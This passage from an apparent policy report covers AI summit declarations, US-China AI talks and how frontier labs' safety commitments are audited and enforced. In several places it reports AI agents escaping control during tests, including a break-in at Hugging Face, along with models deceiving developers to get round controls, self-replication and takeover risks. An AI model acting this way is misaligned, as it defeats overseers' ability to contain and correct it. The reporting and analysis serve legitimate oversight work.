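| New Delhi, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Nothing on racing; favours wider access to AI | 86 countries and two organisations signed, including the US, China and Britain |

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed it, which was unusual for a text on this subject. But the signatories promised only to study the risks and to develop policies that suited their own circumstances.

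The Seoul ministers came closest to addressing self-improvement when they recognised that severe risks could come from "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval. An AI system that copies itself doesn't necessarily become more capable, so this covers only part of the problem. The ministers also planned to work with companies on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. By late 2026, governments had not agreed on any such threshold.

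In Paris, the host government turned the summit towards investment and access. JD Vance, the American vice president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The United States did not sign the summit's statement. Britain also declined, but for almost the opposite reason, saying the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

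The concern in the Paris text about concentrated markets is in tension with worries about a race. More competitors would spread power more widely, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues they would also usually make a disaster more likely. The text doesn't discuss this trade-off.

The New Delhi declaration had the most signatories and required the least of them. It describes secure and trustworthy AI as a basis for public trust and lists projects that countries can join voluntarily. The Trump administration could sign because the text committed it to nothing. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

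Like the Asilomar Principles, the summit declarations could include only modest commitments because almost everyone had to accept them. The summits' one practical result that outlasted the declarations was Britain's AI Security Institute, which was set up around the time of the Bletchley summit and now tests frontier models and advises the prime minister on their risks.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

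These large gatherings avoided the rivalry between the United States and China, so any promise about it had to come from the two countries. On 16 November 2024, in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

The affirmation covers the final decision but not the information behind it. An AI system that misread radar data could wrongly report incoming missiles to a president, and if the president then ordered a launch, the decision would still count as under human control. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly addressed this gap with a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command and communications systems. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes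 in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had jointly pledged to keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision, which is close to what the resolution called for. That vote therefore doesn't show that these countries want machines to launch nuclear weapons. They are evidently more willing to describe their own practice than to let the General Assembly set a rule for them.

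Talks resumed under Trump as part of trade negotiations. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue between the two governments, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the result, which differ mainly in wording.

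| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said that the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)), but China kept writing "AI". Trump uses the new term for the technology in general, so the American text doesn't refer specifically to systems well beyond human ability. Any negotiated limit on superintelligence in that stricter sense would need a different term.

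The incident channel is the more useful of the two agreements, because a government could mistake a cyberattack by runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack by the other state. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

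However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert, or what would happen after one. A government can warn only of incidents it knows about, so the channel will also depend on how quickly companies report them to their own governments.

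The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The next day, Bessent described the unwritten understanding on military decisions in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

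The second version requires very little, since a general's order to start an offensive would count as human involvement even if machines then chose every target. The first version could require a person to approve each strike, which would be hard at the speed of recent wars. Antena 3 reports that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of its war there. One officer working around the clock would have had at most about 86 seconds for each. A large staff could share the work, but the understanding doesn't specify how much attention counts as involvement.

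American diplomats in Geneva mentioned the leaders' discussion of human control that same week while resisting a binding treaty on it. The two positions are compatible if Washington wants human control without outside enforcement. But an oral understanding between two leaders has no text for other countries to sign, and nobody is assigned to check whether either side is keeping it.

The two governments had scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News. As of early December, neither side seems to have announced any result.

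### Why governments race anyway

In July 2025 the American government published its main statement of AI policy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It therefore calls for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and power plants, and exports of American AI to allies. It also supports research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and asks government testers to assess frontier models for national security risks.

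The administration therefore doesn't ignore safety, but its spending suggests that it ranks safety below other goals. The American government's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

In September 2026, after the heads of the largest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. After his summit with Xi, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said that those who wanted to stop American progress did so "because we're leading China by a lot" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the lead at a year to a year and a half or more. VOA reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in November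 he called the technology "almost completely good" and said "we have to be careful" with it, but opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

Trump treats the American lead in AI as something to protect, but a long lead also makes caution less risky. If the United States is 18 months ahead, it could adopt the 90-day waiting period that Amodei wants and still be 15 months ahead, even if the wait stopped all progress. The case against slowing down is stronger if the lead is only six to seven months, as ChinaTalk estimates. Bessent more specifically wants to keep the lead because he sees American models as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese ones that attackers already use. That reason supports building strong defensive AI, which developers could do during a pause in other research.

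The administration has also tried to slow China directly. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. China objected. Washington believes such limits make it safer to be cautious at home, but they also give Beijing reason to suspect that American talk of shared risks is a way of holding China back.

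In a 2017 plan, China's cabinet described AI as a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China a world centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses more on putting AI to use than on building the most powerful model. It sets adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet those targets with models some way behind the frontier, so its plans don't by themselves prove that it is racing towards superintelligence.

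Beijing gives economic growth and self-reliance as its reasons, and American chip controls have strengthened its case for self-reliance. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own supply. China also presents itself as a supporter of international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. This position also serves China's interests, because a country that is behind gains from wider access.

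Chinese officials take loss of control seriously in their published documents. A safety framework published by a national standards committee in September 2024 mentions that AI might copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from people. China's 2017 plan also called for safety research alongside its targets. As in the American plan, though, China set dates for its targets but not for acting on these warnings.

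Both governments therefore accept that AI carries serious risks, and each considers its rival's victory one of them. In the race model, this is high enmity. The planned exchange of testing methods is a sensible first step because it could make both countries' models safer without showing either side how far ahead the other is. When Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up", he was talking about America's lead, which a testing method need not reveal.

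### A call for control

Countries outside this rivalry have less to lose from rules. The president of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and launched it with the prime minister of Norway on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Its first 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya.

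The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Most companies that build frontier models are therefore based in countries whose leaders did not sign. The signatories still have some influence over these companies because they can set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, as the European Union already does.

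The leaders want companies to accept compulsory tests before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The statement warns that AI could develop faster than people can manage, but it doesn't mention self-improvement. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, in The Straits Times, notes that it doesn't ask for a slowdown either. This probably helped attract signatures. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country joined because it wants to use AI and because the risks cross borders, so the safeguards require cooperation.

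The clause about thresholds is the most promising, because it would give governments a trigger for action. But the statement doesn't say where the thresholds would be or who would decide that a model had crossed one. Seven weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research. An institution like the one the leaders described could have called a meeting about this. Instead, the public learned of it from a share prospectus, and no government was obliged to respond. Tests before deployment would not have helped much, because METR traced the acceleration to models that Anthropic was using internally.

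Guterres welcomed the call. Aguirre (2026), responding for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, also welcomed it but said that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. Soon afterwards, Brakel, from the same organisation, demanded immediate limits on self-improvement.

The most prominent government response came from a country that was not an original signatory. On 30 November, Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI could escape human control and called recursive self-improvement "a dangerous tipping point". He was relying on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. The institute also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times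 reports.

Recent cyberattacks were also among Burnham's reasons for speaking when he did. The week before, an attack that he said was AI-assisted had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks show that people can misuse AI, but they are only weak evidence for the separate problem of AI improving itself beyond human control.

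Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute.

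None of the four guardrails specifies when a developer must stop, although the warning that introduced them was about a tipping point. An AI system that could build its successor without people would probably fail the requirement that someone can step in, but a developer might learn this only by trying. The first guardrail could serve as a limit if it required developers to demonstrate control before starting the next round of development.

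The G20 also includes the United States, China and Russia, and its leaders' declarations require consensus. The same rule weakened the weapons mandate in Geneva nine days before Burnham spoke. Trump and Xi may be easier to persuade on AI because both have already said that people should remain in control, and a compact could begin with that principle. Burnham will find it harder to add the independent checks, because the American government rejects global governance of AI and neither the United States nor China has agreed to let outsiders inspect its developers.

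The leaders won't meet to sign anything until November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the summit, and the AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

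## How compliance is checked and what the checks have found

Burnham wants independent experts to check how developers manage their risks. At present, companies usually check for themselves whether they have kept their promises, and outsiders rely on what the companies choose to publish.

### What an outsider can see

Anyone can read a company's safety framework, compare its successive versions and study the system card for a released model. Outside researchers can also run their own tests on the released model. But they can't watch a model in training, see what staff do with unreleased models, or sit in on the meeting that decides whether a safeguard is good enough.

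These limits matter most for self-improvement. If Calder claims that its new model can't help anyone make a dangerous virus, an outside biologist can question the model and try to prove Calder wrong. But to check a claim that AI has not doubled the pace of Calder's research, a sceptic would need the scores of unreleased models and records of who did which work. By the time the public can test a model, that model may already have spent months helping to build the next one.

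METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, shows how much of the evidence is private. METR drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's case depended heavily on such material, so someone with only the public report could follow the argument but couldn't check its premises.

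Companies sometimes volunteer awkward facts. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first, but that the 186-page August edition contained alarming information Anthropic did not have to disclose. He approves of the report on the assumption that the company isn't "silently omitting the worst", which nobody can confirm by reading it.

### Scoring the promises of 2023

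The first large group of company promises came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and let outsiders report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, publish reports on what their models can do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease.

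The testing commitment is relevant to self-improvement because companies agreed to pay significant attention to whether a model can copy itself. It doesn't require them to do anything in particular if they find that it can.

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies on public evidence that they had met detailed criteria for each of the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was just over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero.

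A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, but a company may have good security and choose not to describe it. Companies can also score higher by writing more. OpenAI's high score was not evidence that its AI agents would stay contained during tests, since none of the eight commitments dealt specifically with that.

Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the commitments themselves. The wording was often too vague to show what would count as compliance, and the White House set up no way to monitor the companies or report their actions to the public. They recommend commitments tailored to particular companies and written so that the public can verify them. They point out that a 2024 set of White House commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent already followed some of this advice.

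The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader because it judges whether a company's precautions are adequate, regardless of what it has promised. For the December 2025 edition, the Institute collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire to companies, and a panel of outside experts graded the results. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than today's.

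The Institute organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so it has a position on the subject. A panel that thought ordinary engineering could control such AI might have given those plans higher grades. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, because the same experts applied the same standards to every company.

### Late, missing and rewritten documents

Promises to publish something by a certain date are the easiest to check. The companies that made the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Sixteen had signed in May 2024 and four joined later. METR's list of published policies, compiled soon after the deadline, included 12 companies, 10 of them from the original 16. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among those missing.

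xAI's entry was only a draft, which applied to unspecified future models. The company promised a final version within three months and took six. The delay was a breach, though a less serious one than training a dangerous model without safeguards.

Google's case is harder to judge. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card (Google's term for a system card). It called the release experimental, said that documentation would follow, and published a short model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told critics that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute.

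Neither the Seoul text nor the White House commitments set a deadline for reporting on a particular model, so Google can plausibly deny a breach. But a report is most useful before people start to rely on a model, and any company could delay its report by calling the model "experimental" if that label is enough to justify a delay.

Anthropic's compliance was disputed the same spring. Its 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current policy still didn't define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that the policy did contain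 capability thresholds for ASL-4.

Obsolete accepted that correction but noted that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was getting close, and that the policy still lacked them. The main list of changes on Anthropic's site did not mention dropping the promise, but a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did.

On these facts, Anthropic withdrew the promise seven months before it would have applied, so this was not a breach. But the withdrawal was so inconspicuous that a reporter could reasonably mistake it for one. Companies could avoid such disputes by listing every deleted promise at the top of a new version.

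### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are meant to see what published documents leave out. In September 2026 Amodei said they should verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He called this the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable. Altman matched Anthropic's promise by pledging the same "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

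The first assessor Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly. An assessor that could lose a larger contract has an obvious reason to be lenient, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business.

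METR was a more independent choice, but the terms took some negotiating. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. According to one of the report's sources, Anthropic then became more open.

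Under the agreement announced in mid-October, six METR researchers have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The researchers may not access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

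The last exclusion could affect METR's judgement of self-improvement. METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration is due to AI depends on ruling out other causes, such as a better architecture, which it can ask about but can't inspect.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

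The arrangement led to a METR report on the acceleration of Anthropic's research, published about three weeks after the company announced the agreement. The finding depended on internal models that no outsider could have tested. The report is the best evidence so far that embedded evaluators can check a promise about self-improvement, but because of its redactions, readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

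Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," whereas large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure. He thinks Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable. METR is also at Anthropic by invitation, while bank examiners work for the state and the bank can't remove them.

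### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; talks with pre-approved staff |
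| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | A single run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the assessors will see, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models from different stages of training, depending on what each evaluation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described this as "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools.

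This is still less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem really able to talk to staff, and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly.

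Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects readers from rumors, but interviews are most useful for learning things that nobody wrote down, which are the hardest to establish independently. Apollo is at least allowed to tell the public when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the research teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but this objection is consistent with what less hostile observers say. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the work and considers all four evaluators good choices, but concludes that it "does not meet Altman's commitment". He notes that OpenAI presented the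 programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI, recalls watching auditors bargain for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already made a public commitment. Mowshowitz reports that all three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI fired them over how they shared information with outsiders. They have a grievance, but they also know better than most how such an investigation works.

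OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. OpenAI has so far kept only part of the pledge, and if the pilots lead to continuing access next year, it will have kept the pledge late.

The choice of subjects is also a problem, because none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list, or measure how much AI has accelerated OpenAI's research. When the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra High rather than Critical for self-improvement, outsiders had no independent measurement to compare with that rating.

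More access wouldn't solve everything. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. As AI does more of the research inside companies, the records will grow, and evaluators will have to rely more on the technology they are evaluating.

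Mowshowitz, responding to Amodei's November essay, doubts that either company has fully kept the promise. He thinks even well-meaning laboratories have intellectual property to hide, which makes giving real employee-like access expensive and annoying for them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, aren't among the six.

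Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as deployment. They also have to keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
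4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer improves on older promises because it also applies during training, before a model is released. Waiting for release can be too late, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test of two models, one of them unreleased. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) calls for monitoring "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so a company could add automated AI research but doesn't have to.

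The third layer depends on who the auditor is. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. A company can choose its own auditor and agree on a narrow scope. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as the company intended, so a weak control can pass. The quoted text does not require anyone to publish the results and sets no deadline or penalty.

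Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Mark Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step that every major American laboratory had agreed to several layers of audit. He has a point about breadth, because Meta and xAI had previously promised much less about outside scrutiny than Anthropic and have now accepted the same text.

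But because the accord's text suits all six, it is easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge. OpenAI's four assessments plausibly meet the accord's third layer, although they fall well short of employee-like access. If the accord becomes the usual standard for judging companies, a company could more easily abandon a stronger promise.

### When a promise becomes a duty

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies most heavily to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, notify the state of critical safety incidents (normally within 15 days), and protect employees who report serious dangers. A materially false statement about whether the company follows its framework is also a violation.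 The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The company still writes the framework and can amend it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So the law makes a voluntary promise binding only for as long as the company keeps it in the framework, and the resulting duty is no more specific than the promise.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

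In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which for a large company is far more than California's maximum. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Unlike California's law, the code generally calls for outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found.

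| Subject | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must be public, and the company must follow it | Goes to the EU's AI Office |
| Outside evaluation | Company must disclose how far it uses outsiders | Generally expected under the code |
| Internal use of models | Company must assess catastrophic risks and send summaries to the state | Code covers risks throughout a model's life, but the Act centres on models placed on the market |
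| AI that automates AI research | Not regulated as such | One of the capabilities to consider when assessing risk |

Neither law limits the use of a model for AI research. SB 53 comes closest to supervising it, because large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company that saw no material risk of such an incident could double the pace of its research without having to report it. The summaries that companies send the state are also exempt from public records requests.

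The EU code mentions models that automate AI research or improve themselves, and it covers those that a developer intends to sell in Europe. It is much less clear that the Act applies to a model that a company in San Francisco keeps for its own researchers. Such models caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed another weakness in SB 53. The attack triggered no disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, which opposed SB 53 before it passed, has asked California to extend the law to models still in training. This is a real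 change of position, though an extension would also bind rivals that haven't had OpenAI's bad publicity.

### The accusations against OpenAI

SB 53 had its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its own framework (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity. Midas argued that models at that level also needed safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving their developers. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were needed only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

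If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI was relying on an ambiguity it had written itself. A court might hold that against the company, as courts often do with the drafter of an unclear contract. The court might also hesitate to punish a developer for a reasonable reading of a voluntary document that had only recently become binding.

In September, Midas made a broader accusation. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fitted legal requirements. Under this framework, OpenAI rates each new model from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Midas found none of these ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had rated both models under its older Preparedness Framework, which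 has no separate category for loss of control.

OpenAI disputes Midas's interpretation. It says that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements. Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for the same arrangement, with one document for the law and another for everyday use. In OpenAI's case it may have backfired, because the document written to satisfy the law could be the legally enforceable one.

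Midas has shown that the ratings are missing from the system cards, which is easy to verify, but not that OpenAI never made them. The company could have assigned them privately, and whether that would be enough depends on whether its framework promises to publish them. The attorney general could demand the internal records, but Midas can't. The maximum fine for one violation is little more than a millionth of OpenAI's March valuation.

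California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. The suit came on the day the company announced its four assessors, and the reported claims did not rest on SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing powerful models without adequate security. He also alleges that its assurances about safety were deceptive (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). On that theory, a company can be liable for a safety promise that no AI law required, if it misled people about what it was doing.

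Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) clarifies that these were cases in which OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks. Outsiders would have known little about many of them if Bonta's office hadn't investigated. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records that an embedded evaluator sees only with permission.

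OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July and to stronger safeguards. If other laboratories have had similar incidents, that is a reason to investigate them too, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading.

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each reported incident as one violation, each of the two named defendants would owe about $200,000. The amount could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company develops and tests models. No court has yet ruled on the claims.
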